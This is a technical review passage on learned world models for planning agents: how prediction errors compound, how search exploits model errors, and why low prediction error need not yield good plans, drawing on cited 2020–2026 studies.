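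Aguilar Martín concludes that language models translate the rules they receive and do not infer the missing ones. His experiments support only the narrower claim that the models followed the rulebook when it disagreed with the examples. In one trial, Claude Sonnet examined the mismatches and decided that a draw at the move limit already agreed with the specification. The ARC-AGI-3 agents, including some that ran on GPT-5.4, had no rulebook and inferred rules from play. However, when Aguilar Martín withheld the rules altogether, every program for the chess variant and Trike failed the check. The ARC-AGI-3 agents may have done better because they could choose their own experiments and revise their programs for much longer.

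### Faults that a larger sample misses

Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to make the gap between random and skilled play as wide as possible. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, and takes eight turns. On each turn, the player chooses between two moves, and their type determines which one is safe and which one loses immediately. Each player then guesses the other's type, which the other's moves have revealed. Skilled players always reach the guess, while two players moving at random reach it with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000.

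He gave one player a model with a deliberate fault. The model works out the opponent's type correctly throughout the game, then reverses its answer in the final round. A check on 2,000 random games made 8,156 comparisons and found no mismatch, a result the formula predicts 97% of the time. The player with the faulty model lost all 1,200 of its test games. When both players had correct models, all 1,200 games were draws.

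Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game in which the planner used the true rules exposed the fault. That game reached the final round, and the check found 4 mismatches in 8,190 comparisons, so the model failed. A search of the true game, taking the deepest positions first, found the fault after 17 positions. Such a search is unusually easy in Beacon because every unsafe move ends the game, which leaves only one path to follow.

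Both remedies require access to the true game for testing. An agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have that access, so it would have to choose experiments that lead it to situations where its candidate models make different predictions.

Some faults escape a check of any size because the check never runs the part of the model that is wrong. Aguilar Martín showed this with masked tic-tac-toe, in which neither player can see the centre cell, even after someone plays there. A language model had to write a program with one set of functions for how the board changes and another for what each player sees and can infer. Given the full rules, it wrote both correctly. When he left out the sentence about the hidden cell, the program still predicted every transition correctly, but it gave the right observation only 2% of the time and the right set of possible boards 18%. A transition test starts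 from the complete board and never calls the functions for what the players see. An agent that records its own observations could catch this fault, because they would show an empty or hidden centre where the program predicts a piece.

"Verified" can also mean a much weaker check. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, accept a program if it runs and keeps certain declared conditions true on a set of test cases. They point out that passing this check doesn't establish that the program matches the real dynamics. When a small, 3-billion-parameter language model wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, but none followed every branch of the true rules.

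### Preferring the shortest model

When several models fit the record, a preference for short ones can narrow the choice. Minimum description length makes this preference exact by counting bits:

total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

The best model M of the data D has the smallest total L(M) + L(D | M), where L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down M and L(D | M) is the number needed to write down whatever M fails to predict in D. A lookup table has a small L(D | M) but a large L(M), while an oversimplified rule has the reverse.

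Suppose a robot presses a door button 200 times. Model A, "the door always opens", takes 20 bits to write. Model B, "the door opens unless the warning light is red", takes 35 bits and is true. Each model also needs a list of the presses it predicts wrongly. If there are k of them, stating the number k takes log₂ 201 = 7.7 bits, and identifying which presses they were takes log₂ C(200, k) bits, where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k presses from 200.

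| Presses with a red light | Total for A (bits) | Total for B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7 | 42.7 |
| 1 | 35.3 | 42.7 |
| 2 | 41.9 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 48.0 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 42.7 |

With three or more red lights in the record, B has the shorter total, so the method picks the true model. With one or two, it picks A and treats real failures as noise. With none, it has to pick A, because B's extra condition adds bits and explains nothing. A preference for short models therefore leaves out any extra rule whose condition never occurs in the record, and the probability of no occurrence is (1 − r)^N. The grid agent's mistaken map, which has no barriers, is the shortest of the 256.

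Replay verification requires an exact match, so a single red light is enough to reject A. But a program could still pass by treating that one press as a special case. This takes about as many bits as listing an exception, 35.3 in total, so the program would be shorter than B. In a real case, Tycho's addition rule was wrong even though it was simpler than the lookup table that replaced it.

The result also depends on the language used to write the models. If the language had no short way to describe the warning light and B took 25 more bits, A would have the shorter total until the seventh red light. The method provides no neutral language, and the choice of language matters most when the record is small.

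Short models do have one advantage that doesn't depend on the world being simple. There are few of them, so it is less likely that one fits the record by luck. Aguilar Martín turns this into a bound that holds even if the agent chose its program after seeing the test episodes. Fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs have a length of at most ℓ bits, and allowing for all of them gives

μ ≤ ((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/N

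For a program of 100 bits that passes 2,000 episodes, μ is at most 3.7% with 95% confidence. Language models usually write programs closer to 10,000 bits, and for those the formula gives a bound above 1, which rules out nothing. Passing 2,000 fresh test episodes would limit μ to 0.15% at the same confidence, whatever the program's length, so fresh episodes usually tighten the bound more than any shortening of the program would.

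### Accurate sequences without the underlying law

A model can predict the next step nearly perfectly and still represent little of the current state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the game so far and picks a column at random suggests a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

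A model whose next-step predictions are all exactly right has provably recovered the rules. But in the disc game, a model can be right almost every time without having recovered any of them. Two different positions can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so only a long sequence of moves can distinguish them.

They tested this on a larger scale with taxi trips in Manhattan. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next turn from a trip's start, its destination and the turns so far. There were three sets of training routes: one of shortest paths, one of shortest paths with random changes to street lengths, and one of random walks. Some tests compared two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A model that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after both. When two routes lead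 to different places, it should allow a continuation that is possible from only one of them after that route but not after the other.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same place, same continuations | Distinguishing continuations recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Altered shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The weakness showed up when the researchers forced detours. Without detours, the model trained on shortest paths gave valid directions on 99% of trips. That fell to 66% when they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it considered least likely, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The model trained on random walks held up much better, staying at 97% when random detours replaced half of its turns. Its training data included many streets that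 no shortest path uses.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changed the test trips so that they didn't require planning further ahead than the training trips did, since a failure to plan ahead could look like an incoherent map. It also found that deeper networks did substantially better. The 2024 scores therefore describe the particular networks tested and may partly measure planning.

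Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for a physical law instead of a map. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a search program to find a formula that fit those predictions.

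Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. In five different samples of solar systems, the search found five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law in all five samples.

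The predicted orbits can still be accurate despite this result. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits accurately without a law of force, and an agent that only needs to know where a planet will be could do the same. The missing law matters when the agent asks about something outside the training data, such as the effect of a heavier sun. Part of the failure may come from the data. When the sun is far heavier than the planets, a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so a record of positions contains little information about that mass, even though the force depends on it. But that wouldn't explain the formulas that leave out distance.

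The researchers found a similar shortcut in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often produced a board that was wrong but had the same legal moves as the real one. The original task required them to know only enough about the board to work out the legal moves, and they seem to have learned little more than that.

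What a network learns beyond its training data depends on its inductive bias, the kinds of rule it tends to choose when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues note that earlier researchers recovered the law of gravitation from orbits using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why an ordinary transformer doesn't find the law even when trained on 20 billion tokens.

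### Fitted laws outside their range

Researchers can't read the law that a network uses directly from its parameters. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) instead has language-model agents write their theories as programs. The benchmark has 80 simulated systems from 20 fields, including ecology, mechanics and chemistry. An agent runs experiments within a limited budget and writes equations for the system, then a separate program fits the coefficients. The hidden tests include starting conditions or inputs outside the ordinary range, much longer runs, and interventions, some of which the agent couldn't have performed. For a system without randomness, the agent's final program passes if its average error on the hardest group of tests is less than a tenth of the system's variation.

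GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24.

One failure shows how a better fit can make a model far worse. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash was modelling two populations that feed on hidden resources. Between its first and last programs, its error on the experiments it had bought fell by 76%, while its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126. The first program had a term, −0.054b³, that kept the second population, b, from growing without limit. The last replaced it with a term in b² whose sign depends on the feed rate. At the lowest feed rate, the equation became

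rate of change of b = −0.427b + 0.441b²

The right-hand side is negative when b is below 0.97 and positive when b is above it. In DeepSeek's runs at this feed rate, b never got that high, so the predicted population always declined, as it should. One hidden test used a different feed rate, at which the threshold was 1.8. It started b at 7.3, and the predicted population grew explosively.

Such revisions were common, though usually less extreme. In 235 of the 510 investigations with more than one submitted program, the last program predicted the hidden tests worse than an earlier one. Ji and colleagues examined 48 of these in which both programs had been fitted to the same data. In 35 of them, the last program had the lower training error. However, choosing by training error rarely led an agent to replace a passing program with a failing one, which happened in only 7 of all 720 investigations.

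More data would not have solved most of the problems. Agents often had enough data to fit the right theory, even though the same data did not rule out the wrong one. For each of the 490 failed investigations, the researchers fitted the true equations, with unknown coefficients, to the data from the agent's experiments. The fitted equations passed the hidden tests in 268 cases. In another 180, they passed only if the fitting started from the true coefficients, and in the other 42 the data were insufficient.

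Passing the tests didn't require the true equations either. Of the 230 final programs that passed across all the agents, 224 had different terms from the true program, and 25 had a different number of hidden variables. These programs predict well under conditions far from the data used to fit them, which is much stronger evidence than a good fit. But the hidden tests are also finite, so some of the 224 may fail under conditions the benchmark didn't include.

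## What happens when the model is run forward and searched

Most of the checks described so far start each prediction from a recorded state or follow recorded actions. A planner feeds the model its own predictions and compares many untried action sequences, so the agent's plans can be much worse than one would expect from the model's score on recorded steps.

### How errors build up

If each prediction has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 100-step rollout has a 37% chance of being entirely right (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To raise this to 95%, the model would have to be right on 99.95% of steps. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult situations, so they leave more rollouts error-free than independent errors would. If all the errors fell in the same 1% of rollouts, the other 99% would be entirely right.

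A planner doesn't need every detail of a rollout to be right, but it does need a good estimate of the return. The simulation lemma limits how wrong that estimate can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit it to Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, who published it in 2002 in work on exploration. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a preprint, derive a version for tasks that last a fixed number of steps, H. It assumes that

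- the model and the real environment have the same states, actions and starting conditions;
- the reward at each step is between 0 and R;
- for every state and action, the predicted reward is within ε_r of the true one;
- for every state and action, the predicted and true probabilities of any event at the next step differ by at most ε_p.

Let J(π) be the expected total reward, without discounting, when the agent follows policy π in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) the same quantity in the model. Then

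|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ Hε_r + ½H(H − 1)Rε_p

The first term is the sum of H reward errors. The second comes from errors in the transitions. An error in the first transition can affect the H − 1 rewards that follow, so it changes the expected return by at most (H − 1)Rε_p. An error in the second transition can affect H − 2 rewards, and so on. The numbers from 1 to H − 1 add up to ½H(H − 1).

With H = 20, R = 1, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.01, the bound is ½ × 20 × 19 × 0.01 = 1.9, out of a possible return of 20. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so an error of 1% at each step can soon make the guarantee useless. At 200 steps, the bound is 199 out of a possible 200.

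The lemma overstates the damage at long horizons, as Lobel and Parr show. It treats every step as if the model could misplace another 1% of the probability, which eventually adds up to more than 100%. They instead track the overlap, the share of probability that the model and the environment still assign to the same states. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_p)ᵗ. Their main result is for discounted returns, but the same argument with R = 1 and ε_r = 0 gives a bound for H undiscounted steps of

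H − Σ (1 − ε_p)ᵗ, summed from t = 0 to H − 1

| Steps | Largest possible return | Simulation lemma, ε_p = 0.01 | Bound from the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113.4 |
| 400 | 400 | 798 | 301.8 |

The bound from the overlap can't be improved without further assumptions, because some models reach it. In Lobel and Parr's example, the real environment stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the model, each step has a small chance of moving to a second state that gives no reward and has no exit.

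### When errors cancel or die out

In most environments, prediction errors matter less than in that example. If a model places a robot vacuum 5 cm too far to the left, and the vacuum then drives into a corner, the predicted and real vacuum end up in the same place. Other errors never affect the return. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can be completely wrong about transitions (ε_p = 1) and still predict the right return for every policy. This would happen if the model always got the colour of a lamp wrong and nothing depended on the colour.

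Whether errors grow depends on how the system responds to a small displacement. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, a preprint from July 2026, analyse this for models whose compressed state changes linearly. For a single number, the error e follows

eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + εₖ

where εₖ is the new error at step k and a is the factor by which the system stretches or shrinks the old one. If every step adds one unit of error in the same direction, the total after 20 steps is 2 for a = 0.5, 8.8 for a = 0.9, 20 for a = 1 and 57 for a = 1.1. If a = 1 and the new errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they partly cancel, and the typical total is only √20 = 4.5.

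When a model predicts several interacting numbers, an error can grow before it dies out. Suppose the errors in x and y both shrink by 10% per step, but the error in y is also added to the error in x each time. An initial error of 1 in y produces an error of 3.9 in x after nine steps, although both errors later shrink towards zero. A short test could miss most of this growth.

Measurements in *AnyGoal*, a preprint by Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), suggest that errors in current models reinforce each other. They tested models on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. When they extended the rollouts from one prediction to five, the squared error of five image-based models grew by a factor of 8 to 23. Independent errors that added up would have given a factor of 5. For three models that received exact positions and angles instead of images, the factor was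 roughly 40 to 60, though their errors started very small.

### Searching among the model's mistakes

The simulation lemma compares the same policy in the model and in reality, but a planner also has to choose the policy. If the model's estimate of each policy's return is off by at most 1.9, the policy that looks best in the model can be at most 3.8 worse in reality than the best one. In the worst case, the model underestimates the best policy's return by 1.9 and overestimates the chosen policy's return by 1.9.

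This guarantee holds only if ε_p limits the error at every state and action, but a held-out test measures the average error over recorded states and actions. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma that uses the average error on the training data. This version needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, much like the mismatch in Ross and Bagnell's bound.

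Even errors that average zero can mislead a planner. Suppose it compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is too high by 2.5 standard deviations on average. A given plan has only a 0.6% chance of being overrated by more than that, but there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 100 will be. The average overestimate is 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000.

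In this example, the agent is disappointed but loses nothing, because all the plans are equally good. Now suppose one familiar plan is worth 10 and the model predicts it exactly. The other 99 plans are unfamiliar and worth 8 each, and the model's estimates of them have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar plan has the highest estimate only if all 99 errors are below 2, which happens 10% of the time. The agent therefore picks a worse plan 90% of the time. If the standard deviation were 0.5, it would pick the familiar plan 99.7% of the time. With 999 unfamiliar plans and a standard deviation of 1, it would almost never pick the familiar plan, so searching more plans would make its choices worse.

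Model exploitation is a planner's tendency to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited its model by finding movements that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. A model's errors are usually larger outside the region where it was tested, so the most overrated plans are usually there too, and search tends to move toward them. Search can also favor plans that break a rule random play rarely triggers, if the model wrongly predicts that breaking it will help.

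In practice, the number of candidates can be large. Nam and colleagues' planner drew 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 per plan. The figure for 10,000 independent errors doesn't apply directly, because each round draws sequences similar to the best ones from the round before, and similar sequences tend to have similar errors. But this also concentrates the search around plans that looked good earlier, including those that looked good only because of errors.

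### Cost at the chosen plan

You and colleagues work out which errors matter to a planner that tries to end as close as possible to a goal. Let D(u) be the real final distance from the goal under plan u, and D̂(u) the predicted distance. The planner chooses û, which has the smallest predicted distance, while u* is really the best plan. Since D̂(û) ≤ D̂(u*),

D(û) − D(u*) ≤ [D̂(u*) − D(u*)] + [D(û) − D̂(û)]

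If the distance estimated for each candidate plan is wrong by at most g, the chosen plan's true distance is at most 2g greater than the best candidate's. Part of this loss can come from underestimating the chosen plan's distance, which makes the plan look better than it is. You et al. call a large error of this kind a "hole" and argue that only such underestimates do harm. However, overestimating the best plan's distance can also do harm, because it can make the planner pass over that plan.

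A model can have no error on its training data and still make arbitrarily large errors elsewhere, so a low average error guarantees nothing about plans that go beyond that data. You et al. go further and predict that the correlation between prediction error and success will approach zero. That doesn't follow from the lack of a guarantee. The same training could improve predictions in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, so the correlation has to be measured.

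One study trained models on Push-T and on TwoRoom, a navigation task, with three runs for each combination of task and loss. The rank correlation between held-out prediction loss and planning success was 0.024. The correlation between success and the accuracy of rollouts on states that the planner could reach was 0.62. In one set of three Push-T runs, the prediction losses were all close to 0.01, but success ranged from 78% to 92%.

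With so few runs, both correlations are very uncertain. The losses in that set also varied too little to predict much. Choosing models by accuracy on reachable states did no better than choosing them by their success rate, which You and colleagues report as a negative result. The experiment supports testing on states the planner reaches, but it doesn't show that ordinary prediction loss is useless for telling bad models from good ones.

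They also built artificial systems in which they could vary how far actions led away from the data and how nonlinear the dynamics were there. There was no loss when plans stayed near the data or the system was linear. When plans left the data and the system was nonlinear, the loss was 0.61 in a mild case and 11.9 in a stronger one. Their theory was right about when planning fails, but its upper limits on these two losses were 20.5 and 564, more than 30 times the actual values.

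### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

A planner can fail when familiar positions and actions occur in unfamiliar combinations. AnyGoal has eight variants of four common tasks, all with the same physics as the originals. In each variant, positions, angles and actions stay within the ranges seen in training, but their combinations are rare in the training data. Nam and colleagues trained models only on recordings from the original tasks, then measured prediction error and planning success on the variants.

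The table compares LeWorldModel, which learns from images by joint-embedding prediction, with a predictor of similar design that receives the exact state. The error columns give each model's error on one prediction, which covers five environment steps, as a multiple of its error on the original task. The success columns give the change in success from the original task to the variant.

| Variant | Object contact needed | Error, exact state | Success, exact state | Error, images | Success, images |
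|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR-Route | No | 0.05 | 100% → 100% | 1.1 | 89% → 81% |
| Avoid-T | No | 1.2 | 93% → 100% | 1.4 | 85% → 27% |
| Avoid-Peg | No | 1.5 | 74% → 92% | 6.8 | 27% → 28% |
| Cube-Hop | No | 14 | 30% → 95% | 23 | 31% → 7% |
| Stack-T | Yes | 476 | 93% → 71% | 8.0 | 85% → 46% |
| Push-T Antigoal | Yes | 52 | 93% → 81% | 4.8 | 85% → 57% |
| Extract-Peg | Yes | 54 | 74% → 17% | 4.4 | 27% → 6% |
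| Cube-Diagonal | Yes | 940 | 30% → 19% | 1.7 | 31% → 27% |

The largest multiples are partly due to tiny starting errors. On Push-T, the exact-state predictor had a squared error of 0.000005, so 476 times that is only about 0.002. But its planning success also fell on all four variants that need contact, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation. Nam and colleagues suggest that free movement is easier to recombine because an action has much the same effect wherever the agent is, whereas the effect of a push depends on exactly where the agent touches the object.

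LeWorldModel also did badly on Avoid-T, where the agent only has to move around the block. In the Push-T recordings, an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. The recordings therefore mostly show what happens under the expert's policy π:

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

If the expert always takes the same action in some state, a model can fit the data perfectly while ignoring the action. Such a model predicts the same outcome for every action, so the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

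To look for this shortcut, Nam and colleagues kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed. The prediction changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was more predictable. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because in some places an action has little effect anyway. The Sensorimotor World Model, which is also trained to infer the action from successive states, kept its success rate of 85% on Avoid-T, but its success rate on Stack-T fell from 85% to 32%.

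The error multiples come from recorded trajectories in each variant, so they leave out any further error caused by the planner's tendency to select overrated plans.

### Short rollouts, multi-step losses and replanning

One remedy is to stop a rollout before its errors grow large. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO, a Dyna-style method that trains a policy on short rollouts from states the agent has visited. Murphy recommends starting rollouts at many points along each real trajectory, so that they cover more than the area around the first state. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the limit of roughly 10 steps in such work to the quadratic growth of the error. With ε_p = 0.01, the simulation lemma's bound for a five-step rollout is 0.1 out of 5, or 2%, compared with 9.5% for 20 steps.

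Short rollouts miss later rewards, so the agent has to add an estimate of the value of the last predicted state, and errors in that estimate affect its choices. In the grid example, two-step rollouts from the two left-hand columns would never reach the goal, so without a value estimate the agent would have no reason to go right. Two-step rollouts also wouldn't prevent the mistake at the barrier, because it is one step from a state the agent has visited. Murphy notes that a later version of MBPO varies the length of its rollouts with the model's uncertainty. Planners can also subtract a penalty from the predicted return when a prediction is uncertain.

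Another approach changes the training. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that improvements must come from the learning objective, since a better analysis can't tighten the bound. In a multi-step loss, the model starts from a recorded state sₜ, predicts k steps from its own outputs and pays for the error at each of them:

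loss = Σⱼ ‖ŝₜ₊ⱼ − sₜ₊ⱼ‖², summed from j = 1 to k

This gives the model practice at continuing from slightly wrong states. It also takes more computation, and when outcomes are random it penalizes a good model for not predicting the particular outcome that occurred. The model still trains only on the recorded actions, so the loss doesn't directly correct its errors on other actions the planner could choose.

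In experiments by You and colleagues, average success on Push-T was 91.3% with the multi-step loss and 84.7% with the one-step loss. On TwoRoom, it was 88.7% and 88.0%. One weak run accounts for part of the difference on Push-T, and they say that five runs per method would be needed to establish it. The improvement, if real, would conflict with their claim that rollout training leaves success unchanged because it doesn't correct the model's failures outside the data. Murphy describes a related alternative, in which a model predicts a whole trajectory at once from the planned actions, so it never uses its own earlier predictions as input.

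The agent can also replan often, carrying out only the first action or two of a plan before observing the result and planning again from the real state. This stops prediction errors from accumulating across the whole task, but every new plan requires another search. Replanning can't undo a harmful first action, and it doesn't correct the model. At the barrier, a grid agent that replanned without refitting its model would choose to go right every time.

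Neither of the two 2026 experiments tests frequent replanning. Nam and colleagues' planner made at most two plans per episode and carried out all 25 steps of the first before making another. The planner used by You and colleagues also carried out each plan in full. Some of the models might control the agent better if the planner replanned after every step, particularly in tasks where a small early error can be corrected.

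## When lower prediction error does not give better decisions

A planner can make bad decisions because its model is inaccurate in states where nobody tested it. But even a test on exactly the states the planner reaches can be a poor measure of decision quality, because an average error weights each mistake by its size, and a very small mistake may change a decision.

Suppose a robot must stop within 1.01 metres of a light switch to reach it. Plan A ends 1.00 metres to the left of the switch and plan B ends 1.02 metres to the right, so only A works. One model predicts that both plans end 2 centimetres further left than they do. It puts A at 1.02 metres from the switch and B at 1.00, so the planner picks B and the robot can't reach the switch. A second model predicts both positions exactly but predicts a room temperature that is 5 degrees too high. The squared error is 0.0004 for the first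 model and 25 for the second, yet only the first leads to the wrong plan. Measuring temperature in hundreds of degrees would shrink the second error to 0.0025, still about six times the first.

Ranking two nearly equal options in the wrong order often does little harm. If the robot only wanted to be as close to the switch as possible, choosing B would leave it 2 centimetres farther away. A tiny error does real harm when a limit such as the arm's reach separates the two outcomes, or when a rare rule decides who wins, as the missing tiebreak did in the five-by-five chess variant.

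### Objective mismatch

A world model is trained to predict, but the agent uses it to choose actions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference objective mismatch in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure run. They collected 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared the likelihood each model assigned to recorded transitions with the reward a planner earned by using it.

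Models that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of expert play tended to earn more reward. Likelihood had no clear relationship with reward when it was measured on transitions sampled from the whole range of states and actions, presumably because most of those transitions had little to do with the task.

In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues kept the recordings fixed. They took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to transitions from the agent's own play. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The altered model's plans looked much like the original's except at a single moment. A bad model can therefore be very close to a good one and have just as high a likelihood. The experiment doesn't show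 how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers searched for one deliberately.

As a remedy, they also tried giving more weight in training to transitions closer to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on transitions very near the path did worse, because the planner strayed into states where their predictions were poor.

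### Falling error and the order of plans

Several preprints from 2026 look for the same mismatch in models that predict their own compressed codes. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) trained released versions of LeWorldModel for five more epochs (passes through the data). To get errors in physical units, they fitted a decoder on the codes of real observations, then applied it to the predicted codes.

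On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the first extra epoch cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs cut the error by another 11%, and success ended at 94.7%. Across the 15 models saved from the first extra epoch onwards, five in each of three training runs, the correlation between error and success was −0.010. On TwoRoom, the navigation task, the error fell by 93% and success changed by −0.7 percentage points, with an interval from −4.2 to 3.1.

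A success rate of 94% leaves little room to improve, so Cheung and He looked separately at starting positions that were rare in the training data. The success rate from those positions began at 80%, rose to 89% after one epoch and then stayed between 86% and 89%.

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 15 models differed in error by only about 15% and each evaluation used 50 trajectories, too few to detect differences below roughly 4 to 7 points. On a third task, Cube, the same model scored between 58% and 84% depending on the planner's random seed. Including the original Push-T model changes the correlation to −0.88, almost entirely because of the first epoch. Prediction error could therefore identify a clearly undertrained model, but it didn't help in choosing among models that were already good.

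Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, tested how well a model's scores rank plans. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) points out that only the order of the scores matters, because the planner searches near the best-scoring plans from the previous round. For each of 64 starting states per task, Min and colleagues restored a simulator to that state 300 times and ran a different plan each time, so they knew where every plan really ended. They calculated the rank correlation between the model's scores and the plans' real final errors, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

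Between the first and tenth epochs of training on Push-T, LeWorldModel's prediction error fell by 82%, but the rank correlation rose only from 0.056 to 0.188. These figures are imprecise because they come from one training run, the correlation was 0.312 at the ninth epoch, and the interval for the rise barely excludes zero. The 300 plans also came from the last round of a planner's search, so they were probably similar and hard to rank. On TwoRoom and Cube, the error fell by 68% and 28% without any clear change in the rank correlation.

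The average error can fall this much without improving the order because it has two parts. Let pⱼ be the predicted code for the outcome of plan j, zⱼ the code of the real outcome, and p̄ and z̄ their averages over K plans from the same start. Then

(1/K) Σ ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖²

The first term is an error that all the plans share, and the second is the error in the differences between plans. On Push-T, the shared error fell by 88%, but the error in the differences fell by only 22%.

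A shared error is not always harmless. If the planner scores plans by squared distance from the goal, a shared error d changes the gap between the scores of plans i and j by 2⟨d, pᵢ − pⱼ⟩. The inner product multiplies d by the predicted difference between the plans in each coordinate and adds up the results. Both errors in the light-switch example are shared. The 5-degree error changes nothing because A and B don't differ in temperature, but the 2-centimetre error changes the gap because it lies in the direction in which they differ.

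To see which part matters more, Min and colleagues used the real outcomes to correct one part at a time. They tested four other kinds of latent model on four tasks, with 256 new starts per task. The shared error was clearly the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In 6 of those 14, correcting only the differences ordered the plans better and gave better top-ranked plans than correcting only the shared error, even though it left more total error. In a separate test with LeWorldModel, correcting the shared error worked better on two tasks, so the better part to correct varies. A working agent couldn't make either correction, because the real outcomes aren't available when it chooses a plan.

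Training with squared error can also make a model underestimate the effects of actions. When it is uncertain which way a push will move the block, the model lowers its expected error by predicting a smaller movement, as with the ghost in the maze. After further training with squared error on Push-T, the predicted differences between plans 100 steps ahead shrank from 71% of their real size to 25%. Min and colleagues tried other training objectives to prevent such problems. Some improved the predicted differences, but none of those they tested in planning clearly raised success above ordinary training of the same length.

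### When the planner's score is at fault

Better predictions can't help a planner that scores them badly. Min and colleagues tested for this by giving the planner's scoring rule encodings of the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones. On Push-T, LeWorldModel's rank correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.631, so inaccurate prediction caused much of the problem. On Cube, it rose only from 0.020 to 0.033, so even with perfect predictions the planner could hardly have identified the best plan.

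In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, Singh (2026) also found that more accurate models did better on near goals, but that accuracy did not predict success on distant ones. The reproduced model reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away, although it had three times as many steps for the distant goals. The original researchers' released model reached 84% and 14%.

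Singh's follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), compares four models. The table gives one-step error as a share of the error from predicting that nothing moves. The last column shows how well the distance between two positions' codes tracks the real distance between the positions.

| Model | One-step error | Goals reached at 100 steps | Rank correlation of code distance with real distance |
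|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early run 2 | 0.83 | 80% | 0.87 |
| Singh's early run 0 | not reported | 66% | 0.85 |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.12 | 26% | 0.45 |
| Original released model | 0.41 | 14% | 0.42 |

Singh says that success at this distance falls as accuracy rises. The table doesn't quite support this, because the most accurate model did better than the original one. Ranking the models by success does give exactly the same order as ranking them by the last column. But there are four models with one training run each, and the two early runs also differed from the others in how they processed actions and past frames.

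The planner scores each plan by the squared distance between the predicted final code and the goal's code. In the corrected model, the average distance between codes was 15.9 for positions less than 20 units apart, 20.7 for positions 100 to 120 units apart, and 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. From far away, the agent could therefore improve its score by moving further from the goal. In 26 of the 37 failures at 100 steps, the agent ended further from the goal than it began.

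The codes did contain the agent's position, and a linear formula recovered it almost perfectly. Singh kept the model and changed only the scoring rule. Scoring plans by the distance between recovered positions raised success from 26% to 88%. Scoring them instead with a small network that estimates how many steps separate two frames raised it to 98%. The network had learned from recorded journeys that travel between two points on opposite sides of the dividing wall takes longer than their distance suggests.

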